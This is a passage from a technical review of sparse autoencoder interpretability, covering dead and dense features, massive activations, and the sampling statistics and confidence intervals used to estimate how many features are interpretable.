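When γ is high, using more text barely lowers the predicted share of dead features. At γ = 15, raising N from 10,000 to 1 million lowers it only from 40% to 38%, while at γ = 2 it falls from 3.1% to 0.9%. Most of the features that seem dead at γ = 15 could hardly fire on any text of the same kind, but many of those at γ = 2 would fire if the text contained a strong enough signal.

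SAEs that keep only the k largest activations have more dead features, because a feature's pre-activation must be both positive and among the k largest on at least one token. The predicted dead fraction for these SAEs is approximately Φ(t − C/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) and n is the number of features. With n = 8,192 and k = 64, t is 2.42, and the predicted dead fraction at γ = 15 is 98%. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3, a protein model, have a γ of about 15, and in both about 98% of features were dead at the start.

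### The test on 454 layers

Simon and colleagues tested the theory on 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, image, protein and DNA models. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead features was 0.82 for features that never had a positive pre-activation, and 0.89 for features that never reached the top k. The formula was less accurate where activations had many extreme values. In some ESM3 layers the strongest signal was about 8 times the spread instead of 4.3, so some features that the formula counted as dead were not dead. The derivation also assumes independent samples, so it has the same weakness as the silence formula.

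These correlations concern SAEs before training. Features can revive during training, and γ alone doesn't determine how many will. After the same amount of training, 98% of features were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for the ESM3 layer with a similar γ. A feature with a permanently negative pre-activation can revive only if training adjusts the SAE's bias b to cancel the mean, which takes longer when the mean is larger. AlphaFold3's mean was about 160 times as large as the ESM3 layer's.

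The share of dead features can differ as much between layers of one model as between separate models. With identical settings, SAEs on ESM3 had more than 80% dead features in early layers and less than 20% in later ones. Language models were much less affected, but they supplied only 87 of the 454 combinations, and all of them were fairly small. For each language model that Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on, they could get an SAE with no dead features. At layer 11 of GPT-2, for example, 33% of features were dead before training, but that figure is a poor guide to how many would remain dead afterwards. The theory explains the extreme rates in protein models better than it explains the 65% in Claude's largest dictionary.

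### Removing the shift

If the mean causes the deaths, subtracting it should prevent them. Simon and colleagues did this by setting the SAE's bias b to the centre of the activations before training. The share of features that were dead at the start of training fell from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. In layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead after ordinary training, about 25% with the auxiliary objective that Gao and colleagues use, and almost none with centring.

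Centring also produced more useful features. On the same layer, a centred SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured 73. An interpretability rate that covers only live features would not show that the uncentred SAE captured fewer concepts.

In some models, the share of dead features depends on how the centre is defined. In ModernBERT, a language model, a few tokens with extremely large activations pull the ordinary average away from the typical token. At layer 16, 55% of features were dead without centring and 89% were dead after subtracting the ordinary average. Subtracting the geometric median instead left no dead features. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, and extreme tokens affect it much less.

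Centring doesn't help when the activations vary along only a few directions. In Evo1, a DNA model, 4 of 4,096 directions account for 99% of the variation. The top k features are nearly always ones aligned with those directions, and 73% of features were still dead at the start of training after centring. Rescaling the activations so that every direction varies equally reduced this to zero, although the SAE then gives as much weight to minor variation as to major variation.

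Training can also kill features that were alive at the start. In a centred SAE on an image-generation model, the mean caused no dead features at the start, but about 80% of features died under the strongest sparsity penalty tested. Gao and colleagues likewise start the bias at the geometric median, but still report up to 90% dead features without further countermeasures. A low γ therefore rules out one cause of dead features, so researchers still have to count them after training.

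## Outlier features: what fires abnormally often or strongly

Dense features are SAE features that fire on more than about 10% of tokens, the opposite extreme from dead features. Researchers also use "outlier" for residual stream coordinates with constantly large values and for single enormous values at particular tokens, neither of which is a feature.

### Three kinds of outlier and how to test for them

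A feature is called dense if it fires on a large share of tokens, by convention more than 10%. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), for example, looks for features that fire on more than 10% of tokens in at least one language's text. Whether a feature counts as dense depends on the text used. A feature that fires on 60% of Korean tokens and nowhere else is dense on Korean text, but it fires on only 0.6% of tokens in a corpus that is 1% Korean.

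An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream whose average is large compared with its variation between tokens. Simon and colleagues use this definition, which fits the earlier example of a coordinate that is always about 1,000 with a spread of about 1. An older rule counts a coordinate if its magnitude exceeds 6.0 at more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens. This rule doesn't test for a constant value, since the coordinate could be ordinary on up to 94% of tokens. It also depends on the scale of a model's activations. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) found no outlier dimensions in any of its 6-billion-parameter models. It then lowered the threshold to 4.2, at which exactly one coordinate of its smallest model qualified, and most of the models it compared still had none.

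*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single number, at one token and one coordinate, whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, a short passage produces about 40,000 numbers after each layer, and at most four of them are massive. These appear in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. Setting the massive activations to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their averages changed almost nothing, so the model seems to use them as constants. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single coordinate in the input to one MLP block controls whether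 they appear.

Sun and colleagues also applied the 6.0 rule to LLaMA2-7B and found 10 outlier dimensions, none of which contained massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) divides a coordinate's magnitude on the first token by its magnitude over all tokens, which helps to distinguish massive activations from outlier dimensions. A ratio far above 1 suggests massive activations at the first token, while a coordinate that is consistently large across tokens should have a ratio near 1.

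| Kind of outlier | What the labeller counts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dense feature | Features | Fires on more than 10% of tokens |
| Outlier dimension | Coordinates of the residual stream | Average is large compared with the variation between tokens |
| Massive activation | Single numbers | Magnitude is above 100 and about 1,000 times the median or more |

Percentages of outlier dimensions, massive activations and outlier features have different denominators. LLaMA2-7B's 10 outlier dimensions are 0.2% of its 4,096 coordinates. Its four massive activations are 0.01% of the activation values for a short passage and a far smaller share for a long one, because their number stays the same. Neither percentage measures how many features are outliers.

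A firing-rate test also misses features that are abnormal only in strength. An SAE feature that represents a massive activation at the first token fires once per passage, which is about 0.1% of tokens in 1,024-token passages. A labeller can catch such features by comparing each feature's maximum activation with the median maximum for the layer.

### Why dense features come in pairs

The most detailed study of dense features is *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. It mainly covers Google's Gemma 2 2B, using public SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer.

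Many dense features come in antipodal pairs, two features with nearly opposite directions. An SAE feature's activation can't be negative, so a single feature can't represent both the positive and negative values of a quantity. Suppose the residual stream's component along some direction is +2 early in a sentence and −2 late in it. The SAE uses one feature for the positive values and another, pointing the opposite way, for the negative ones. One of the two fires on almost every token, and each fires often enough to be dense.

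The study gives each feature i a pair score, which is its best match with any other feature j:

sᵢ = max over j of [cos(encoder i, encoder j) × cos(dictionary direction i, dictionary direction j)]

If two features' encoder weights have a cosine similarity of −0.95 and their dictionary directions have a cosine similarity of −0.97, the score is 0.92. Two nearly identical features would also score close to 1, but the researchers found none. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The researchers found the same trend in GPT-2 and in two SAE designs.

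Two dense features may therefore be the two halves of one scale, and a labeller may find it easier to interpret them together.

### Six classes of dense feature

The study sorts dense features into six classes, each with an automatic test:

| Class | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4, positive or negative, with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | A layer 5 feature that is active at the beginnings of sentences |
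| Context-binding | Steering changes the topic as predicted in more than 75% of cases | A layer 12 pair that separates healthcare from a press conference in one text, and casino facts from the search for a buyer in another |
| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder weight lies in the 10 directions that least affect the scores of next tokens | A layer 25 pair that tracks how uncertain the model's prediction is |
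| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character | A layer 25 feature for which 98 of 100 tokens start with R |
| Part of speech | Balanced accuracy above 0.75 when predicting its firing from whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | A layer 2 feature that fires on such words, while its partner fires on names and on words like "the" and "in" |
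| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction in which activations vary most | A pair that reconstructs most of that direction |

In the context-binding test, the researchers let Gemma continue a text, first normally and then while steering its activations towards one or the other feature of a pair. A language model judged whether each continuation was more like passages where the first feature had fired or passages where the second had. Steering succeeded if it changed the judgement in the intended direction. For the healthcare-and-casino pair, the judge found 4% of cases unclear when the comparison passages came from the same text, and 71% when they came from other texts. This suggests that the pair's meaning is specific to each text, although the researchers could not rule out an abstract property that nobody has recognised.

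Nullspace features are useful because the model rescales the residual stream before it computes the scores of next tokens. Suppose only the first of two coordinates directly affects the scores, and the model rescales every list to length 1. Then (3, 0) becomes (1, 0), but (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), so the second coordinate shrinks the first by 40%. Smaller scores are closer together, which makes the prediction less certain. When the researchers removed the layer 25 pair's direction, the predictions became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed.

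These classes cover less than half of all dense features. The researchers think some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of rarer features.

### How the mix changes with depth

In layers 0 to 4, the number of features just above the 5% and 10% thresholds sometimes jumps, mostly because of part-of-speech features. These jumps don't appear at thresholds of 20% or 30%, so the count of outliers in early layers depends heavily on the threshold. Features that track sentences and paragraphs are common before layer 10, while those that track distance from the start of the text occur throughout the model.

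The share of dense features is stable from layer 5 to layer 23, then rises in the last two layers, where many dense features directly affect the output. Context-binding features are most prominent in the middle layers. At layer 25, the final layer, 40% of dense features are nullspace features and another 20% are alphabet features, which are dense only in this layer.

The researchers also compared the subspaces that each layer's dense features span, meaning all the directions that combining those features can produce. These subspaces were similar within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, but differed between the two groups, and they changed again in the last few layers. An early layer's dense features are therefore a poor guide to a late layer's.

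### Are dense features training artefacts?

The argument that dense features are artefacts starts with the sparsity penalty, which in many recent SAEs is based on the number of features active on each token. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that this penalty depends only on the average firing rate. One feature that fires on 50% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 features that fire on 0.1% each, so the penalty does little to discourage dense features if they help reconstruction.

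The design and settings of the SAE also affect how many features fire often. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) compared an SAE that keeps the 50 largest activations with a gated SAE that averages 37 active features per token. The top-50 SAE had 261 features that fired on more than 1% of tokens, and the gated SAE had 8. With 100 active features per token, Anthropic found dozens of features that fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. It concluded that dense features did not seem harmful in its sparser SAEs.

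Some dense features may be left over from the SAE's initialization. Before training, the activations' large average leaves some features dead and makes about as many others fire on every token, and training may not change all of them. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that dense features are unusually similar to the SAE's bias b. Since b represents the constant part of the activations, some dense features may also represent that constant part.

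The main evidence on the other side is a retraining experiment in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*:

1. The researchers trained an SAE on layer 25 and found the subspace that its dense features span.
2. They deleted that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left.
3. As a control, they deleted the subspace of an equal number of ordinary features and trained a third SAE.

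The new SAE learned almost no dense features, while the control still had many, with dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 features. If training produced dense features regardless of the data, they should have reappeared in step 2. Longer training did not remove dense features.

But the experiment does not show that each dense feature is a unit of the model. The workshop paper found that SAEs with different random starts learn nearly the same dense subspace but different individual features within it. Two labellers using different SAEs could therefore disagree about every dense feature even though the SAEs had learned nearly the same subspace.

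Nor does it show that an SAE has to represent this subspace with dense features. Smith and colleagues added a term to the penalty that grows with the square of a feature's firing rate fᵢ. In effect, the total becomes

penalty ∝ Σ (fᵢ + fᵢ²/f₀)

where f₀ sets the rate above which the extra term dominates. With f₀ = 0.1, the feature that fires on 50% of tokens costs 3.0, while the 500 rare ones together cost about 0.5. This largely eliminated dense features, with only slightly worse reconstruction. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of SAEs for newer Google models, used a similar penalty and eliminated every feature above 10%.

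Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was an improvement, because the penalty may split a dense feature into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. One commenter objected that dense features might together describe a subspace that the model uses, so splitting them could raise interpretability scores while making the SAE less faithful to the model. The team agreed this was plausible.

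Dense features also persist in very large dictionaries, where one might expect them to split even without a special penalty. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the ten densest of 30 million features in a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what MLP blocks compute, and found plausible meanings for six, including commas, newlines and content words. These features did not form antipodal pairs, so the pairing may be specific to SAEs.

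The evidence best fits a mixed explanation in which the model has directions that are active on most tokens, but the training method determines how many dense features an SAE uses to represent them and exactly where those features point.

### Why a labeller may reject a working feature

Several of these classes are hard to recognise from the text that activates them. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash described the context-binding feature from five passages at a time. Its descriptions were specific when all five came from one text, such as the band Greta Van Fleet or the effect of trauma on children, but vague when they came from different texts, such as "specific, identifiable entities or concepts". A labeller normally sees passages from many texts, so would probably either call this feature polysemantic or accept a description too vague to predict anything.

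Alphabet features have a simple description, but it concerns the next token. The passages that activate the R feature may have nothing in common except that a word starting with R is likely to follow. A labeller could easily miss this from the activating text alone, but would probably notice it at once if also shown the promoted tokens. Promoted tokens don't help with nullspace features, because these features mostly promote tokens that the model rarely saw in training. Principal-component features are generally not interpretable at first sight either.

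A "no" from the labeller is therefore correct about the activating text, but it would be wrong to conclude that the feature does nothing. Dense features may be harder to label in other kinds of model too. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein model, found almost no clearly interpretable features in a high-frequency band and moved its main sample to rarer ones. McDougall and colleagues found that more frequent features scored only slightly lower.

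### A separate label, or polysemantic?

A researcher can give outliers their own label or count them as polysemantic. The choice has little effect on the usual interpretability rate if dense features are rare. Layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B has just over 100 dense features, about 0.6% of the dictionary, so relabeling them changes the rate by less than one percentage point.

They account for much more of the activity. Each fires on at least 10% of tokens, so on average at least ten of them are active on any token. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also weighting each feature by its firing rate:

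weighted rate = total firing rate of interpretable features ÷ total firing rate of all labelled features

Suppose an SAE has 9,900 ordinary features that each fire on 0.4% of tokens and 100 dense ones that each fire on 20%. A labeller finds a clear meaning for 70% of the ordinary features and 40% of the dense ones.

| Treatment of dense features | Usual rate | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate label, left out of the rate | 70.0% | 70% |
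| Judged by meaning like the rest | 69.7% | 60% |
| All counted as polysemantic | 69.3% | 47% |

A separate label is better, because calling all dense features polysemantic makes a claim about their meaning that nobody has checked. But the weighted rate then omits a third of the SAE's activity in this example, so a study should also report how many dense features there are, how often they fire and how many have a clear meaning.

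Labeling outliers does not make SAEs with different penalties comparable. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* have no dense features by the 10% test, so their share of outliers is zero regardless of the model's activations. If the penalty has split dense features into rarer, uninterpretable ones, those count as ordinary features and lower the measured share of features with a single meaning.

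## How many features and examples to sample

Rating a whole layer by hand takes too long, so most published interpretability rates come from a sample. The SoLU raters read 60 neurons per model, and Kissane and colleagues read 30 features per layer. If a researcher draws the features at random, the rate in the sample estimates the rate in the layer, and a confidence interval shows how far off the estimate may be due to chance in the sampling. The interval does not account for wrong labels, or for a researcher who picked the most interesting features.

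### Three confidence intervals

Let n be the number of features in the sample and p̂ the share that the rater found monosemantic. The simplest 95% interval treats p̂ as if it followed a bell curve around the true rate p:

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 1.96

If 24 of 30 features are monosemantic, the square root is 0.073 and the interval runs from 66% to 94%.

This normal approximation, also known as the Wald interval, uses the sample rate to work out its own margin of error. If all 30 features are monosemantic, the margin is zero, which would mean that the whole layer is certainly monosemantic. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the margin from the true rate. It contains every p that satisfies

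|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

and solving for p gives the limits

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper–Pearson interval is calculated without the bell curve. If 24 of 30 sampled features are monosemantic, the lower limit is the rate at which a sample of 30 would contain 24 or more monosemantic features only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which it would contain 24 or fewer 2.5% of the time. Software can solve for both limits, as NIST, the US standards institute, shows in its statistics handbook.

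| Monosemantic in the sample | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 65.7% to 94.3% | 62.7% to 90.5% | 61.4% to 92.3% |
| 29 of 30 | 90.2% to 103.1% | 83.3% to 99.4% | 82.8% to 99.9% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% | 88.4% to 100% |

A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often intervals based on the normal approximation do so, and found that the percentage varies erratically with the true rate and the number of draws. With 100 draws, it is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% but 91.1% at 10.7%. At a true rate of 50%, it is 95.1% with 17 draws but only 91.9% with 40. These jumps occur because the number of successes must be a whole number. Many textbooks allow the normal approximation when a researcher can expect at least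 5 or 10 cases of each kind, but that condition doesn't guarantee 95% coverage, since 40 draws at a true rate of 50% easily meet it.

For samples of up to 40, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the very similar Bayesian Jeffreys interval. For larger samples they recommend the Agresti–Coull interval, which at the 95% level amounts to adding two successes and two failures to the data and applying the normal approximation. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, so it suits a study that must not overstate its certainty, but it is usually wider than necessary. The normal approximation is good enough for planning, and for reporting rates between roughly 20% and 80% from a few hundred features. It is unsafe for rare labels even in large samples. With 592 draws and a true rate of 0.5%, its 95% interval contains the true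 rate only 79% of the time.

### Features needed for a given margin

Turning the normal approximation around gives the sample needed for a margin of d:

n = z²p(1 − p)/d²

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 50%, so a researcher who can't estimate the rate can assume 50%, and the sample will be large enough whatever the true rate is.

If the sample is a sizeable part of the layer, the researcher needs fewer features, because each one rated leaves less of the layer unknown. For a layer with N features, the finite-population correction is

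n′ = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)/N)

The last column applies it to 3,072 neurons, the number in each layer of GPT-2 Small.

| 95% margin | Rate of 50% | Rate of 80% | Rate of 50%, layer of 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 | 61 | 93 |
| 5 points | 385 | 246 | 342 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 683 | 793 |

Halving the margin of error requires sampling four times as many features. The total number of features matters much less. For a margin of 5 percentage points, a sample of 376 is enough for an SAE with 16,384 features, and 385 is enough for an SAE with one million or 34 million.

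The sample has to come from the set of features that the rate describes. If the rate covers only live features and 20% of the dictionary is dead, a researcher who samples from the whole dictionary needs to draw about 481 features to get 385 live ones. A researcher who samples from a list of live features needs to draw only 385.

### What it costs to compare two layers

Comparing two rates takes more features than estimating one, because both rates are uncertain. The usual plan sets two error rates. The test should find a difference only 5% of the time when there is none, and should detect a real difference of a given size 80% of the time. The second figure is the test's power. For true rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of features per layer is

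n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| True rates | Features per layer |
|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 81 |
| 80% and 70% | 293 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,094 |

With 30 features per layer, the chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70% interpretable features is only about 14%. A sample this small can show that most features in every layer are interpretable, but it can't rank the layers unless the differences are very large.

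A study of a whole model also makes many comparisons. Twelve layers form 66 pairs, so if all the layers had the same rate, tests at the 5% level would produce about three false differences on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Detecting a difference between rates of 80% and 70% in a given pair then takes about 660 features per layer, or nearly 8,000 for the model. At the SoLU raters' pace, that is 130 to 260 hours of work.

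The SoLU study's 64-layer result shows how easily a difference can be too small for its sample. Raters marked 33% of 60 ordinary neurons interpretable and 42% of 60 SoLU neurons, which is 20 and 25 neurons. The standard test divides the difference by its standard error, using the pooled rate p̄ = 45/120:

z = (0.417 − 0.333) ÷ √(0.375 × 0.625 × (1/60 + 1/60)) = 0.94

A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 35% of the time, so the data do not show that the two models differ. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −9 to +26 points, which just includes the 25-point gain in the smaller models, so the apparent weakening of SoLU in the largest model is also uncertain. Comparing the 8-point gain there with the 25-point gain across the four smaller sizes gives a p-value of about 0.09. Detecting a true difference between 33% and 42% with 80% power would have taken about 450 neurons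 per model.

### Stopping early

These calculations assume that the researcher fixed the sample size in advance. In practice, a researcher might check the results after 100 features and stop if the difference is already significant. Checking five times at equal intervals, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of finding a false difference from 5% to about 14%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with this problem for experiments that change a model's internal activations and score the effect. The statistics apply to the average of any score between 0 and 1, including a yes-or-no label. Instead of one interval, the researcher calculates a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that all contain the true value together with a probability of at least 95%. The researcher can then stop at any time for any reason. The simplest version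 gives the nth interval an error allowance of

δₙ = 6 × 0.05 ÷ (π²n²)

These allowances add up to 0.05 over all n. The margin after n features is √(ln(2/δₙ)/2n).

This freedom requires a larger sample. A margin of 5 points takes about 4,170 features with this formula, compared with 738 for the corresponding formula with a fixed sample size and 385 for the normal approximation. A more efficient version uses bets. For each candidate rate m, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on the labels at odds that would be fair if m were the true rate. Nobody can expect to profit from fair odds, so if m is correct, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The researcher rules out every m for which the money reaches 20 units. In Asiaee's experiments, betting cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30. The reduction is largest when the scores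 vary little, so it would be smaller for a layer where half the features are monosemantic.

Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, uses similar methods to test individual SAE features. The test repeatedly removes a feature, measures whether the model gets worse at a task, and updates an e-value with each result. Like the gambler's money, the e-value has an expected value of at most 1 if the feature has no effect. Since the procedure tests many features, it also controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the features it reports. With K candidates and a target rate of 5%, it finds the largest k for which k features have e-values of at least K/(0.05k), and reports those k features.

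Khera tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 Small on a task in which the model must work out which of two people in a sentence received something. Six passed the threshold, an e-value of at least 297, and five of those have published interpretations that fit the task. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes a rival method for the same purpose, using knockoffs, which are artificial decoys with the same statistics as the real features. That method found no features on Khera's task. The paper criticises manual interpretation for giving no statistical guarantees about the share of reported features that are real.

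Both methods test whether a feature matters for a task, not whether it has one meaning. A feature that fires on text about law and on text about cooking could pass either test. Controlling false discoveries is useful for publishing a list of particular features, but an ordinary confidence interval is enough for estimating the fraction of features that have one meaning.

### Four labels at once

A study that reports the shares of monosemantic, polysemantic, outlier and dead features makes four estimates, so the chance that at least one 95% interval misses its true share is higher than 5%. The Bonferroni correction gives each interval an error rate of 1.25%, which raises z from 1.96 to 2.50 and makes the intervals about 27% wider. Keeping all four margins within 5 percentage points then takes up to 624 features instead of 385.

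Suppose a researcher labels 400 features drawn from a whole dictionary. The simultaneous Wilson intervals are:

| Label | Features | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic | 240 | 60% | 53.8% to 65.9% |
| Polysemantic | 100 | 25% | 20.0% to 30.8% |
| Dead | 52 | 13% | 9.4% to 17.8% |
| Outlier | 8 | 2% | 0.9% to 4.6% |

The outlier interval is the narrowest in percentage points but the least informative, because its upper limit is five times its lower one. A fixed margin is a poor target for rare labels. By the formula in Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a NIST guide, 35 tests are enough to estimate a rate of 10% to within 10 points. But that interval runs from about zero to 20%. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, therefore argue for setting the margin in relation to the rate itself. For a relative margin r, the sample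 is

n = z²(1 − p)/(r²p)

Estimating a rate of 50% to within a quarter of its value takes 61 features. Estimating a rate of 2% with the same relative precision, to within half a percentage point, takes about 3,000. If 2% of features have a given label, a sample of 60 has a 30% chance of containing none of them.

A program can count dead features and outliers across the whole dictionary, so these counts don't require sampling features. The researcher can then use the human ratings for the labels that depend on meaning.

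Activation counts also allow stratified sampling, in which the researcher divides the features into groups and samples each group separately. For example, layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B has about 100 dense features in a dictionary of about 16,000. A random sample of 385 would contain two or three of them, far too few to say how many have a clear meaning. It would be better to label all 100 and take a random sample of the rest. To get the rate for the whole dictionary, the researcher weights each group's rate p̂ₕ by the group's share of the dictionary, Wₕ:

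p̂ = Σ Wₕp̂ₕ, with variance Σ Wₕ²p̂ₕ(1 − p̂ₕ)/nₕ

Stratifying also helps when the rare label depends on meaning. Suppose 2% of a dictionary's features are polysemantic, and a clustering program flags 5% of all features as suspicious. Of the flagged features, 30% are polysemantic, compared with 0.5% of the rest. A random sample of 400 features has a margin of error of 1.4 points. Rating 200 flagged and 200 unflagged features reduces the margin to 1.0 point, about as much as doubling the random sample would.

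The Wilson interval still works with such a design. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, published by Statistics Canada, replaces n in the equation with an effective sample size. In this example, the effective sample size is 772, the size of the random sample that would have the same variance, and the interval runs from 1.2% to 3.2%.

### Examples per feature

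A rater who sees too few examples may miss a second meaning. If the second meaning accounts for a share s of a feature's firings, the chance that m random examples all show the first one is

P(missed) = (1 − s)^m

| Share of firings | 10 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples | Examples for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 1% | practically zero | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 59 |
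| 2% | 82% | 67% | 36% | 149 |

The number in the last column is roughly 3/s, for the same reason as in the rule of three.

Seeing the second meaning once may not be enough, because a rater can dismiss a single odd example as noise. Under the SoLU study's 80% rule, raters are supposed to do so. If the second meaning accounts for 10% of a feature's examples, a rater who sees 20 examples has a 39% chance of seeing it fewer than two times. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 46 examples.

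The formula assumes that the examples are a random sample of the firings. Among top examples alone, s may be zero, in which case adding more of them won't reveal a second meaning. Sampling evenly across the activation spectrum can make a weak second meaning more or less common than it is among all firings, so s must be its share under the sampling method used. Firings often come in runs, so several examples from one document may provide little more information than one.

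Missed meanings bias the measured share of monosemantic features upwards. Suppose 60% of a layer's features are monosemantic, and the other 40% each have a second meaning that accounts for 10% of their examples. With 20 examples per feature, even a perfect rater will see only the main meaning in about 12% of the second group, call those features monosemantic, and report a share of about 65%. Rating more features narrows the confidence interval around 65%, which makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

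Checking whether a feature stays silent on text that fits its description raises a further problem, since most random text has nothing to do with the description. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain a lizard. A random sample of 90 has a 40% chance of containing none of them. Oikarinen and colleagues solved this with importance sampling, which selects useful inputs more often and then corrects for having done so. They used a cheap image model, SigLIP, to guess which images contained the concept, and favoured those where both the guess and the neuron's activation were far from average. Each rating then gets the weight

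w = (chance of selection in a random sample) ÷ (actual chance of selection)

If half of the draws come from 200 suspected lizard images and half from the other 9,800, each rating has a weight of 0.04 in the first group and 1.96 in the second. The weighted average still estimates the result for all 10,000 images. Oikarinen and colleagues needed about one thirtieth as many ratings as with random sampling. Asiaee recommends taking a fixed share of the draws from the ordinary distribution to limit the weights. If that share is one half, no weight can exceed 2.

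They also had to choose between more images and more raters per image. At most budgets, the error was lowest with only one or two raters per image, depending on how they combined the ratings. They settled on 90 images and two raters per neuron, which cost $0.72 per explanation. In a pilot test, this gave an average error of 12% to 16% in the correlation between a neuron's activations and the concept.

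### More features or more judgements per feature

The same choice arises between features and judgements. If a study makes m judgements on each of n features, the variance of the average score in a large layer is

σ_f²/n + σ_j²/(nm)

Here σ_f is the spread of true scores between features and σ_j is the spread of judgements about one feature. If the total number of judgements, nm, is fixed, the second term is constant and the first shrinks as n grows. Judging each feature only once therefore gives the most precise average.

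In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this in a pilot with human ratings of 80 neurons from DINOv2, an image model. They used the average over all the data, 0.5555, as the reference. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the data, 200 times for each design.

| Design | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units, all their data | 0.559 | 0.029 |
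| 30 units, all their data | 0.554 | 0.014 |
| 60 units, all their data | 0.555 | 0.006 |
| 80 units, 1 image, 1 trial | 0.548 | 0.038 |
| 80 units, 1 image, 3 trials | 0.548 | 0.028 |
| 80 units, 10 images, 1 trial | 0.551 | 0.008 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that covering more units stabilises the average faster than judging each unit more carefully. But the reference is a sample of only 80 units, so the figures understate the error. Any 60 of those units include most of the reference, so their average is bound to be close to it. The standard deviations for 10 and 30 units fit a spread of about 0.098 between units. If so, 60 units from a large layer would have a standard error of about 0.013, twice the figure in the table, and the reference would have one of about 0.011. The figures for designs that use all 80 units leave out this last error. Including it strengthens the argument for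 more units, because extra trials on the same 80 cannot remove it.

The main study followed this advice and covered 545 to 1,305 different SAE features per model. It chose the three features that mattered most for the model's prediction on each of 559 images, so its scores describe important features rather than a random sample of the dictionary.

The argument for sampling many features applies to average scores, where errors on separate features tend to cancel out. It fails for judging whether a feature has a second meaning, because too few examples always bias that label towards monosemantic. A sensible plan is to decide first how small a second meaning must be detectable, set the number of examples accordingly, and use the rest of the budget for more features. One rater per feature is usually enough to estimate the rate, with a second rater on a subset to measure disagreement.

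### Correcting for wrong labels

If the researcher knows how often a labeller is wrong, the rate can be corrected. Two numbers are needed. The labeller's sensitivity, Se, is the share of truly monosemantic features that the labeller calls monosemantic. (A feature's own sensitivity to matching text is a separate matter.) The specificity, Sp, is the share of all other features that the labeller rejects. If the true rate is p, the labeller will report

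q = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a labeller recognises 90% of monosemantic features, rejects 70% of the others, and labels 66% of all features as monosemantic. The corrected rate is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 60%.

The division also increases the uncertainty. With 385 features, the reported rate has a margin of 4.7 points, and the corrected rate has a margin of 7.9 points if Se and Sp are known exactly. If Se and Sp are estimated from 50 monosemantic and 50 other test features, the corrected rate's margin is about 14 points, and adding test features would reduce it more than enlarging the main sample. When Se and Sp add up to 1, the denominator is zero, because the labeller labels both kinds of feature monosemantic equally often and the labels contain no information.

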